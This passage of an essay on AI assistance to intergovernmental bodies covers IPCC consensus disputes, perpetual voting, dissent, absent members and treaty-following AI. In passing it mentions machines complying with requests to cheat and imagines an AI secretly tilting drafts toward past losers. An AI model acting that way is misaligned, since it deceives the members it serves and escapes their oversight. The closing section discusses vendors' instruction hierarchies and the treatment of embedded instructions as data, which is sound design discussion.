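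Vincent Conitzer and others argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind of feedback they give and how to combine it. An intergovernmental body has an advantage here because its rules already set out who its members are and how their votes count. But members' votes on sample answers during training would not be decisions the body had adopted, and the AI could not learn from them what members will want after the next flood.

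Some newer methods use chance to deal with cycles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) links recent work on AI training with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. The rule picks an option by lottery, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat this one on average in a majority contest. In the relief fund's cycle, each plan would have a one-in-three chance. This is even-handed, but ministers might struggle to explain at home that a computer drew lots for $6 million, and could prefer to divide the money or take turns.

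A secretariat can at least test whether its model favours a particular plan or position in the list. Staff can give it the three plans in all six orders, described at equal length, and ask for a recommendation each time. If it nearly always chooses shelter, or whichever plan comes last, they should have it set out the options without recommending one.

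## What waiting for consensus has cost and protected at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a rule for what to do when consensus fails, but its members are very reluctant to use it. Between January 2024 and October 2026, governments met six times without agreeing on when to publish their next three climate reports, and they never settled it by a vote.

Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. The 195 member governments then approve summaries of this work. Their approval gives the summaries a standing that an ordinary scientific review lacks, but requiring it also lets one determined government slow the process down.

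### The rules on paper

The IPCC's principles require members to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If the Panel, the members' plenary, judges that consensus is not possible, it decides procedural matters under the voting rules of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN weather agency that helped found the IPCC. When the disagreement is about a report, members explain their differing views and can ask to have them recorded.

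Read literally, the IPCC's rules entitle a government that dislikes a sentence in a report to have its dissent recorded, but not to have the sentence deleted. In practice, delegates work towards wording that nobody in the room opposes.

Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, governments endorse different texts to different degrees. They "accept" the full reports, which means they regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line. They "adopt" the longer part of the synthesis report section by section. Only the summaries for policymakers need "approval", which means governments discuss and agree on every line.

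### Line by line

Before governments meet to approve a summary, the report behind it goes through two rounds of review. Experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts get at least eight weeks for the second. Governments then comment on the draft summary. At the session, the chair puts a sentence on the screen and delegates object or suggest changes. The scientists who wrote the report are present and can reject wording that their chapters do not support. If delegates can't agree, a smaller group meets separately to look for wording they can all accept.

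In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on cutting emissions. The American economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards in an open letter that delegates would pass only text on that subject that made no government uncomfortable. Almost 75 per cent of that part of the draft disappeared, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Stavins did not accuse the delegates of bad faith, because their job was to defend their countries' interests. Governments also removed figures that showed emissions by countries' income group, which might have affected arguments about who should cut the most. The material stayed in the underlying report, which far fewer people read.

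Berlin was not typical. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent reports. Politically sensitive passages shrank, however, when governments could not reach consensus on them. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, most changes came before the final session, as authors revised the draft in response to governments' written comments. These figures suggest that large deletions are uncommon, but they are weaker evidence about whether findings were softened, because adding qualifications also makes a sentence longer.

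Different governments press for changes to the wording. Quartz reported that at the 2018 session on the 1.5°C warming report, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Norway weakened language on cutting emissions, and China tried to remove a central finding on how fast emissions must fall. Such attempts do not always succeed. The approved summary still states that carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 in scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

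### Four timetables

The IPCC's seventh round of assessment began in July 2023. It will produce separate reports on the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit climate change. In earlier rounds, governments took between seven and 23 months to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* from April 2026. This time, they had been trying for more than three years when they met in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

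The dispute is mostly about the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Its technical phase ends in June 2028, and governments draw political conclusions at the COP33 climate summit that November. The IPCC has known about the awkward timing since 2017, when members considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with interim updates, or keeping the seven-year cycle and adding special reports. According to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), the task group on the subject also ended in deadlock.

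In Addis Ababa, a negotiating group reduced seven options to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Reports ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

The proposed dates for the physical science report differ by only a month. The first and third options are nine months apart on the impacts report and ten months apart on the mitigation report. An AI mediator could point out how close members are on the physical science report, but it should not record a date for it as agreed. Either camp might refuse to settle that date separately, to keep its bargaining power over the other two.

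None of the options would deliver the impacts or mitigation report before the technical phase ends. Even under the fastest option, the reports would arrive during the political phase, when delegates have little time to study them.

### Reasons for speed and reasons for delay

According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Vanuatu has argued that a delay would deprive countries of scientific information before important meetings. Saint Kitts and Nevis said the faster schedule was not rushed, because this round has fewer special reports than the last. Luxembourg pointed out that the last round was slow partly because of the pandemic.

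India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time for the IPCC's report. They argue that developing countries have fewer people to review drafts, and that their researchers need longer to publish studies before the IPCC's cut-off date for considering them. India also objects to organising the IPCC's work around one political process. Kenya says the debate is about capacity, not politics, in response to the suspicion that these arguments are a pretext (Matiashe, 2026).

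The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters attend the closed sessions, noted after the Lima meeting in October 2025 that members in both camps appeal to inclusivity. France has complained of attempts to slow the reports "arbitrarily". Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction but that some comments on inclusivity were legitimate. An AI that labelled each objection sincere or tactical would probably get some wrong, and one government can have both kinds of reason at once.

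The IPCC's rules do not settle the argument either. IPCC chair Jim Skea has cited a rule that sessions should be coordinated, as far as possible, with related international meetings, which favours the faster timetable. But under the IPCC's procedures, the scientists in charge should also avoid or at least minimise overlaps between government reviews of different reports, which favours the slower one. The co-chairs replied in Lima that the overlaps were meant to let experts see two drafts side by side. An AI assistant that stopped at the first relevant rule it found could confidently tell either camp that the rules supported its position.

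Skea's paper for Addis Ababa attributed one of the options to submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. According to Bomzan, India said this was unfair to governments that had stated a preference on some elements but taken no position on the rest. An AI preparing such a paper could describe each option only by its dates and list separately which elements each government had asked for.

### Money as a deadline

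For two years, the lack of a timetable did little visible damage because the IPCC could plan one year at a time. Climate Analytics (2025), a research group that favours the faster timetable, describes how the members, meeting in Lima, adopted a budget for 2026 alone as a last resort. Authors met and wrote drafts, and Skea said in April 2026 that the science had not been held up.

This approach stopped working for 2027, when the timetables begin to require different meetings and review periods, so a budget that paid for one set of meetings would favour one timetable. Saudi Arabia had warned in March 2026 that putting off the timetable until October might leave the IPCC without a budget, and it did. Skea suspended the Addis Ababa meeting without agreement on a timetable or a budget, calling it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session.

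The IPCC's trust fund was shrinking because spending exceeded contributions. The Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained that without an adopted budget, the secretariat also could not spend the money it still had. Before November's climate summit, scientists working on the reports issued an open letter about both the funding and the timetable (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

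Members met again online in the first week of December, with many African delegations missing, and agreed on a partial budget for 2027. They put off deciding on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea called the deal a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session.

The IPCC's press release was more positive, announcing an agreement that let work continue on all the planned reports and quoting Skea on the "constructive tone" of the talks. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science report, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. A secretariat's AI that relied only on the press release would give delegates an accurate but far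 too favorable account. It should work from the text of the decision and state what the budget leaves out.

### Why nobody called a vote

The IPCC already votes to elect its leaders. Skea won the chair in 2023 by 90 votes to 69, according to Carbon Brief. A publication date also looks like the kind of procedural matter for which the fallback to voting exists.

In Bangkok in March 2026, Germany and France wanted the reports of past IPCC sessions to show which country had said what, and Panama wanted them to include the number of speakers on each side. Saudi Arabia opposed including the numbers, arguing that every member's view has equal weight. India said that under consensus it does not matter how many countries speak for or against a position. Belgium replied that the request was only for transparency and that nobody was asking to move away from consensus, according to the Earth Negotiations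 Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026).

Even members that were losing patience with the deadlock over the timetable did not publicly ask for a vote. One possible reason is that the Panel must first judge that consensus is impossible, and if that judgement also needs consensus, the states that expect to lose the vote can block it. Those states could also argue that the timetable is not a procedural matter, and so not open to a vote, because it determines which studies are published in time to be considered.

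A vote could also hurt the winners later. A government that lost on the timetable would still take part in approving the summaries, where it could contest every line. If members got used to voting, a future majority might try to vote to remove an inconvenient finding. Small island states, which want speed now, would have much to lose from that.

IPCC members could not agree on the reports of the Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima sessions, so they deferred all three. An AI asked to summarise those sessions would have had no approved record to rely on, and would have had to decide for itself whether to say how many members held each view. Several IPCC members would not accept the IMF board's fixed vocabulary, in which "most" means fifteen directors or more. Until the Panel decides, the AI could follow the secretariat's existing format for official drafts and keep a full transcript, so that staff can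 produce a more detailed record if members ask for one.

The size of the majority for the faster timetable is also unclear. Bill Hare, who heads Climate Analytics, says most countries support it, across regions and levels of development. That is plausible given the groups involved, but the majority is inferred. Only 106 members attended the Bangkok session, and some had no instructions to negotiate on the timetable.

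### What consensus bought

The main benefit is that governments find it harder to dispute a finding they have approved. In 1995, after long arguments and objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, they approved the statement that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". The wording was cautious, but oil exporters had let it pass. Hare told Carbon Brief that during the first global stocktake, IPCC scientists could use the reports to push back when countries made weak arguments.

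Approval does not guarantee that governments will act on a finding, or even welcome it. In December 2018, two months after the IPCC approved the summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate meeting "welcome" the report. The United States had also said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Still, other countries could quote a text that all four governments had let the IPCC publish.

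Consensus also gave members who wanted a slower timetable influence over it. After the first proposal failed, the co-chairs came to Lima with an offer of longer reviews and later approval dates, moving the impacts report from June to July 2028 and the mitigation report from July to September. In Addis Ababa, the members who wanted later dates got their own option onto the final list. Under majority rule, members who wanted a faster timetable might have had little reason to make these concessions.

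### What it cost

Each failed meeting helped the members who wanted a slower schedule more than those who wanted a faster one. In August 2024, some members still hoped to have all three reports before June 2028. By October 2026 this no longer looked feasible, although the Panel had never rejected that timetable. Skea had said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 required a decision before the end of 2026. The Singapore meeting falls after that deadline, so if Skea is right, the members who wanted a slower schedule will have got much of what they wanted without persuading the others or winning a vote.

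The damage to climate policy is harder to estimate. Varadhan (2026) warns in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that countries may have to decide their next steps without consensus on issues such as how far some warming can be reversed. De Pryck points out that they can draw on other reports, including the UN Environment Programme's yearly comparison of promised and necessary emissions cuts. Hare fears that less reliable sources will fill the gap. Matti Goldberg, a former official in the UN's climate secretariat, thinks that timely reports would put more pressure on countries to be ambitious but would not change their basic interests. A delay of nine or ten months therefore probably weakens the stocktake without deciding its outcome.

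The long meetings have also excluded some of the countries that the slower camp wants to include. The Hangzhou session in early 2025 ran over by more than 30 hours, and many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. Those delegations lost the protection of consensus because they were no longer there to object. Observers in Lima also spoke of "deepening mistrust", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

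Some evidence suggests that disputes over procedure and disputes over science make each other worse. Merner (2025), who attended the Hangzhou session for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports in *Delays and Disagreements* that governments also weakened scientific language there.

The case for insisting on consensus is much stronger for the summaries than for the timetable. A summary is useful in later negotiations because no government blocked its wording, and a vote of 150 to 45 would give the 45 an easy way to dismiss it. A government's objection to the publication date does not make a finding on sea-level rise less credible. Governments that want a slower timetable can fairly reply that the date affects whose research gets into the report. Members could partly meet that objection by first reaching consensus on minimum review periods and a cut-off date for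 new studies, then voting on any other dates still in dispute.

### AI and the literature

The IPCC has an obvious use for AI because its authors have far too much to read. The three main reports of the last round together cited about 66,000 studies. The physical science report alone drew 78,007 review comments, or about 333 for each of its 234 authors.

Software can already help find relevant studies. Max Callaghan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, used a language model to identify roughly 100,000 publications on the observed effects of climate change. They also found that strong evidence of effects that humans may have caused was about twice as common for high-income countries as for low-income ones. A better search engine would not close that gap, because it cannot find studies that were never done for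 lack of money. It might help find research in languages that IPCC authors do not read.

AI could also help show how much of the timetable dispute is about capacity. A ministry with two climate experts could use it to translate a draft, see what had changed since the last version and sort its own comments, which might make an eight-week review easier to manage. If governments with this help still objected to the faster timetable, their remaining objections would be about something other than capacity. Help with reviewing would not fully answer Kenya's complaint, because its researchers also want time to carry out and publish studies.

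Using AI to assess the studies raises harder questions. IPCC authors must judge how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree, and express this in standard terms such as "medium confidence". They must also identify dissenting views that have significant scientific support. A model may suggest a confidence level or group similar comments, but it should show the authors the studies that support a different conclusion, since language models have tended to under-represent minority views when summarising opinions. The authors must also answer the review comments themselves, because reviewers do not get the hearing the process promises them if a model writes all 333 replies.

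Confidentiality is a more immediate problem. The IPCC gives reviewers its drafts in confidence and forbids them to distribute or quote the drafts publicly. An author or official who pasted a draft into a commercial chatbot could break that rule if the company kept the text. A system on the IPCC's own servers would be safer.

The Panel last updated its rulebook in 2013, long before today's language models. The IPCC's possible use of AI was among the issues at the Addis Ababa session, according to Carbon Brief. But in March 2026, members could not agree on how to review their general procedures and left the matter to future sessions "as appropriate". Adding rules on AI to those procedures would require consensus, which members have also failed to reach on the timetable. A single government could block any rule, whether it permits AI or restricts it. Meanwhile, authors may adopt the tools anyway,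 and members would find AI harder to restrict once the reports depended on it.

### A summary that nobody approved

An AI could write a clear summary of an IPCC report in minutes. The summary might be more informative than the official one if, for example, it restored the emissions figures that governments removed in Berlin. Such a summary could be useful to a student or a journalist.

A negotiator needs text that governments have agreed to. If an AI's summary states that rich countries caused most past emissions, a delegate can reply that their government never agreed to that sentence, even if the chapter behind it supports the point. That objection is much weaker when the sentence comes from a summary that governments approved line by line with the authors in the room. An accurate AI summary would still lack that standing, even if models played the 195 governments in a simulated approval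 session, because no government would have agreed to anything.

The AI can still help people use the approved text by linking each statement to the line it comes from, keeping the confidence level, and marking anything drawn from the underlying chapters, which governments accepted without discussing each line. If it replaces "medium confidence" with "scientists have found", it strengthens a claim that the authors and governments deliberately limited.

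The relief fund could face the same problem after the flood. Suppose its members approve a summary of the damage line by line, and leave out a sentence in the engineers' report that blames the disputed territory's authorities for a broken dam. The AI can use the full report to help staff decide which villages need tents first, and can give it to any member that asks, if the fund's rules allow it. But it should not put the sentence back into a summary issued in the names of all fifteen members, even if the engineers are right.

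## What the AI owes members who lose the vote or cannot take part

A government that joins a body with majority voting accepts that it will sometimes lose. The relief fund's four objectors could lose the vote on the flood payment and win the next one, on wells or warehouses. They have much less reason to stay or keep paying if the same governments outvote them every time.

### Losing ten times out of ten

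Suppose the fund's members form a bloc of ten and a bloc of five, which disagree on ten decisions. The larger bloc has exactly enough votes to prevail, so it wins every time. If we count each member's result on each decision, members get their way in 100 cases out of 150, or 67 per cent. That average looks respectable even though five of the fifteen members never get their way.

If each bloc won in proportion to its size, the score would be about seven to three. In 2020 the computer scientist Martin Lackner proposed a family of rules for this purpose, under the name perpetual voting. They take past decisions into account and give more weight to voters who have lost. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, study several of them. Under one, every member starts with a weight of 1, which falls to 1/2 after one decision that goes its way, 1/3 after two, and so on. The option with the most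 weight behind it wins. If ties go to the larger bloc, the first six decisions turn out like this:

| Decision | Weight of the ten | Weight of the five | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | Ten |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Ten (tie) |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5 | Five |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | Ten |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Ten (tie) |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | Five |

After ten decisions, the larger bloc has won seven and the smaller bloc three, no matter which bloc wins the ties. But governments now get the outcome they want in 85 of 150 cases instead of 100.

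The rule has other problems. It counts every decision equally, so the five might win three votes on office leases and lose the one on a border. A member could also keep its weight high by pretending to dislike decisions that were going to pass anyway. And a single government that had lost fourteen times in a row would override the other fourteen governments, and few treasuries would accept that for a fund they pay into.

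The agenda also affects how long the five can keep losing. If the fund first takes four decisions that everybody supports, each member's weight falls to 1/5, and the ten then win five disputed decisions in a row before the five draw level. Lackner and Maly therefore ask whether a rule ignores uncontroversial decisions, and this one does not. They also prove that no rule based only on a count of wins, or only on a count of losses, can limit how long a losing streak lasts.

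An AI should not introduce such a rule unasked, even if it seems fairer than the one the members have. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) restates an agent's basic duty in agency law to act only within the authority its principal has granted. It adds that instructions are usually ambiguous, so an agent must use some discretion. But a general instruction to treat members fairly is not an instruction to change how much their votes count.

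The AI could also compensate past losers by drafting each new compromise a little closer to the side that lost last time. That would have a similar effect to changing the votes, and members would find it harder to notice. The AI can instead show all fifteen members that the same five have lost ten votes in a row. The members could then adopt a new voting rule, take turns on certain questions, or leave things as they are.

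### How states disagree without blocking

A state that dislikes a text the others want already has several ways to protect itself. Some change its obligations, and others only record its disagreement.

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change how certain provisions apply to it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not make a reservation that the treaty prohibits or that defeats the treaty's object and purpose. An opt-out usually applies to a later decision. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, but its founding convention lets members exempt themselves from such a decision by objecting in time. Norway objected in time, and its whalers still hunt commercially. Software that checked compliance with the suspension would be wrong to list Norway as a violator, because the suspension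 does not bind it.

In an explanation of vote, or of position if there was no vote, a delegate tells the meeting how the government understands the text or why it voted as it did. The explanation does not change the state's obligations. A state can also dissociate itself from a consensus by letting the text pass but declaring that it does not join the agreement on some or all of it. Argentina did this in September 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote the Pact for the Future, a broad set of commitments on subjects from peace to technology. A summary saying that all 193 members endorsed the pact would leave out the step Argentina took to protect its position.

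Recorded dissent can also matter years later, for example when lawyers argue over whether a practice has become binding custom. A state that objected from the start is in a better position if its objection was recorded.

### Reporting disagreement and giving equal service

An AI that writes summaries should therefore distinguish these forms of disagreement. A state that dissociates itself from one paragraph, for example, has not rejected the whole text. Language models tend to lose minority views when they condense opinions, so the AI should attach each government's statement verbatim and link any summary to it. It should do the same for states that won the vote, because some may have voted yes for reasons they want on record.

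A member that loses a vote should also keep receiving every service. The four objectors are still entitled to the same delivery reports, translations and legal texts as the ten. There is a small precedent at the IPCC, which in 2016 recognised the importance of a one-day briefing to help developing countries take part in its work and noted that the briefing should be open to all members.

Equal access can still produce unequal service. If a delegation of forty and a delegation of two share an AI that answers requests in the order they arrive, and every delegate asks equally often, the larger delegation gets twenty times as many answers. When the system is busy, the AI could rotate among delegations rather than individual delegates.

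Opt-outs need stronger protection than a sentence in the AI's instructions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a framework in which an agent must prove that an operation respects agreed constraints before the operation can run. A computer checks the proof, so the parties do not have to trust or inspect one another's agents. If the relief fund let members keep their contributions out of disputed territories, its payment system could reject any transfer without a proof that it respected those restrictions.

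This would work for a rule about which account pays for what, but not for "as appropriate", which someone would have to define before writing it as a formal constraint. The proof also covers only the cases in the framework's model of the world. If staff had entered the wrong border, the AI could prove that a payment respected the opt-out and still send the money to the wrong side of it.

### A meeting that half a continent missed

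These protections can help members only if they are able to take part. When the IPCC's Addis Ababa session ran over in October 2026, many delegates from small and vulnerable countries had to go home. IPCC chair Jim Skea called inclusive participation "essential" (Ligaiula, 2026, *Chair Skea warns against excluding vulnerable nations from IPCC decisions*). The IPCC then resumed the session online, which kept out many delegations for other reasons.

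Before the December meeting, more than 30 African countries wrote to the secretariat to warn of unreliable electricity and internet, time differences and a lack of suitable places to join from. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries were able to take part. By his account, more than four in five of Africa's 54 states missed a meeting that settled part of the IPCC's budget for 2027.

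Members with small delegations can miss negotiations even when a body meets in person. For the Addis Ababa session, the IPCC offered travel money for one participant from each developing country or country in economic transition, and governments had to apply by late August. One person cannot sit in the plenary and a smaller negotiating group at the same time. The group working on the report timetable was set up only on the second day, and Bomzan reports that it first ran past its allotted time on the second-to-last day. A delegate in another room that evening could have missed the talks that produced the seven options.

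An AI could make online meetings less dependent on a good connection by sending each new draft as a few kilobytes of text, with the changes marked, and accepting replies by email or text message. Just before a decision, it could also tell the chair which delegations had lost their connection. This matters most under consensus, because a disconnected delegate cannot object. The AI could not fix a power cut at a ministry, and the chair would still have to decide whether to wait.

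If delegates came to need an AI service to follow the drafts, those with poor internet connections would fall further behind. The secretariat should make sure that a delegate with only a telephone and a printed text can still take part.

### Whether silence is consent

International law sometimes treats silence as consent. Under the Vienna Convention, a state normally accepts another state's reservation to a treaty if it does not object within twelve months of being notified or by the date it joins the treaty, whichever is later. WHO's health regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. In July 2025, the United States rejected amendments to the regulations that WHO's members had adopted the year before.

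In both cases, states agreed beforehand what silence would mean, and they have months to react. Without such a rule, or if a member could not reply in time, an AI should report that the member has not answered, rather than that it has no objection.

Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* that treating absence as tacit consent is unfair to people who are absent for reasons beyond their control. To test whether AI could vote in place of absent voters, they simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Software learned each voter's priorities from the options they had previously approved, then voted on their behalf when they were absent.

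Absence generally made the results less fair, with longer losing streaks and less equal influence. Under simple approval voting, however, it could help the minority, because enough majority voters were sometimes missing at once. The stand-ins brought most results close to those with full attendance. With them, fairness stayed relatively stable until voters missed more than half the rounds, when the software had too few real votes to learn from.

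These simulated voters were easier to imitate than governments. Their priorities never changed, whereas a real government may reverse its position after an election or in exchange for a concession. The software also predicted their choices with much the same formula that the simulation had used to generate them. The majority and minority were equally likely to be absent, but the delegations missing from the IPCC's online meeting came disproportionately from one continent. A system that is fair on average over 50 rounds can also get one important vote badly wrong, such as a vote on a border.

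An AI should not cast an absent member's vote based on a prediction of how that member would vote. If the rules allow proxies, a government could make the decision itself and authorise the AI to vote for it on a specific text within stated limits.

Even if the AI used predictions only to advise the chair when to wait for missing delegations, the chair would wait for those whose votes might change the result and start without the others. A better rule, such as a one-hour pause whenever more than five delegations have lost their connection, would treat all missing delegations alike.

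### What a majority cannot order

Some protections must hold even when a majority votes against them. Suppose ten members of the relief fund tell the AI not to notify the other five of the next meeting. The fund's founding treaty gives every member the right to attend, and the ten cannot remove that right with an ordinary vote. They also cannot have the AI alter the record of how members voted. A few limits apply even if all fifteen agree. For instance, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a norm that international law allows no exceptions to, such as the bans on genocide and slavery.

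In January 1959, a majority of the members of a new UN shipping agency broke its founding treaty when they elected its fourteen-seat safety committee. The treaty reserved at least eight seats for "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia had the third-largest registered fleet and Panama the eighth, but the members elected neither. Opponents argued that foreigners owned most of those ships. The members asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and in 1960 it found by nine votes to five that the committee did not comply with the treaty.

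### An AI that refuses to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose this kind of limit for AI agents, which would loyally follow their principals' instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. Their proposal is for agents that states deploy for their own purposes, under treaties about AI, but a secretariat could use the same design with its organisation's founding treaty.

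In the simplest version, the agent writes out its legal reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes an action:

1. It looks for ways in which the goal or the plan might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty names, and ranks the readings.
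4. It estimates whether the risk of a breach is acceptable, by a standard that the treaty or that body can set.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The best argument for the proposal is that it would help governments trust one another's treaty commitments. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse, leak it to the press, or worry about prosecution, but a merely loyal AI has no such reasons to hesitate. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people who delegated tasks to machines behaved less honestly, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. Governments that know this will trust one another's promises less. If each could verify that the other's AI agents would refuse to break the treaty, both could rely on it with fewer intrusive inspections.

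Outvoted members have a further reason to want an AI that refuses to breach the founding treaty. The treaty is the only text that every member has accepted, including those that lose every vote, so the AI would be holding the majority to terms the majority had also agreed to.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its conclusion. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal for assuming that an AI can "reflect" on legal questions and then decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss much of this problem themselves, citing tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary law but had not used that method to reach their own answers. States might settle for testing the agents on many cases until they accept the conclusions, much as people judge a court by its rulings without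 knowing what the judges were thinking.

A treaty breach can also go unnoticed when several agents split a task. One might choose the recipient of a payment, another might book trucks, and a third might release the money. Each could find its own step lawful even though the whole operation broke the treaty, so at least one agent has to check the complete plan.

### When members read the treaty differently

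A more serious objection is that members disagree about what treaties mean. An AI serving the shipping agency would have had to decide whether a "ship-owning" nation is one where ships are registered or one whose citizens own them. Judges split nine to five on the result. The problem grows when each state has its own agents. Governments normally want their lawyers to find a defensible reading that favours them, so their agents could all follow the same treaty and still act differently.

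Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that some differences will arise and suggest that states may tolerate small ones. For larger ones, they suggest longer and more precise treaties, since an AI can consult a text that diplomats would find unwieldy. States could also agree on special definitions and rules of interpretation, and set up a tribunal or similar body of people with the final say. That body could rule on hypothetical cases so that the agents had rulings to follow before a real dispute arose.

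The tribunal is the most convincing part of this answer, because a judge chosen by the members decides instead of the AI. In the shipping case, the members had an answer in less than eighteen months. More precise drafting helps less with phrases that states leave vague on purpose, and Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that a long, detailed treaty may not be politically feasible. A tribunal can also stop working, as the WTO's Appellate Body has.

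Maas and Olasunkanmi think treaty reservations need not be a problem as long as each state's agents know which version of the treaty binds that state. This is harder for a secretariat's AI, which serves all the members at once and would need to know every version and apply the right one to each member.

The acceptable level of risk also determines how much power the objectors have. If the AI refused whenever it saw a 10 per cent chance of a breach, a minority could stop almost any decision by finding one respectable lawyer with an unusual reading of the treaty. A secretariat's AI should therefore refuse by itself only when the breach is plain, for example if staff ask it to pay for a proposal that received nine votes when the treaty requires ten. In doubtful cases it should refer the question to people, as it would with any unclear mandate.

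### The four objectors and the silent member

Suppose the relief fund meets and approves the flood payment by ten votes to four, with the silent member absent. The AI carries out the decision. In the record and any press release, it writes that the fund decided by ten votes to four with one member absent, not that "the international community" supports the payment. It attaches the four opposing governments' explanations of their votes, including any statement that the payment does not affect who owns the territory, and sends those governments the same delivery reports as everyone else.

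One of the four might write that none of its money may go to the territory. The AI can honour this only if the fund's rules allow it. If they do, and all four opt out after contributing $3 million of the fund's $15 million, a payment of $2.5 million must come from the other $12 million. This is partly bookkeeping, since the four's money then covers more of the fund's other work. But their ministers can still truthfully say at home that they did not pay, which may be enough to keep them in the fund.

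Before the vote, the AI should send the silent member the draft in that member's working language and, if no reply comes, ask staff to telephone. The member's government may be undecided, may prefer not to offend either side, or may have had no electricity for a week. The AI should make the same effort for any member that has not replied, whichever way it expects that member to vote. Because an absence counts against the proposal, the ten supporters have a reason to find the missing delegate that the four objectors lack.

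If the delegate arrives the next day, the AI provides the full record and explains how to add a statement or propose a new decision. It does not change the count or the entry marking that government "absent".

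## How current models treat instructions from parties who disagree

A secretariat that adopts an AI model also takes on the developer's rules about whom the model should obey. Developers wrote these rules mostly with companies and their customers in mind. Researchers have only recently begun to test what models do when several people give them conflicting instructions.

### Where a member state ranks

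OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that a "chain of command" gives each instruction an authority level, and the model should follow the higher level when instructions conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits. Developers, the businesses that build products with the model, direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026 but kept this order, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

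The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly ranks Anthropic first, then "operators" (the businesses that deploy Claude), then users. The ranking is not strict, because users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove.

Neither ranking has a place for a member state. The relief fund would fit into them roughly like this:

| Place in the ranking | Who holds it in the relief fund |
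|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | The vendor |
| Business that deploys the model | Secretariat staff who write its standing instructions |
| User | The staff member or delegate who types a request |
| Text with no authority of its own | Letters, web pages and resolutions that the AI reads |

This nearly reverses the fund's own order. The members, who are supposed to be in charge, come last, and a foreign minister's letter ranks below a request from the intern who uploads it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version of the Spec as putting untrusted text at the bottom, and Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information rather than orders. This suits letters, because an AI that follows only adopted decisions should treat them the same way.

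An adopted decision also reaches the model as a document, so the secretariat has to state in the standing instructions that such decisions bind the AI and explain how to recognise one. The priority given to the vendor's instructions is harder to fix, because the secretariat's instructions cannot override those of the company that trained the model.

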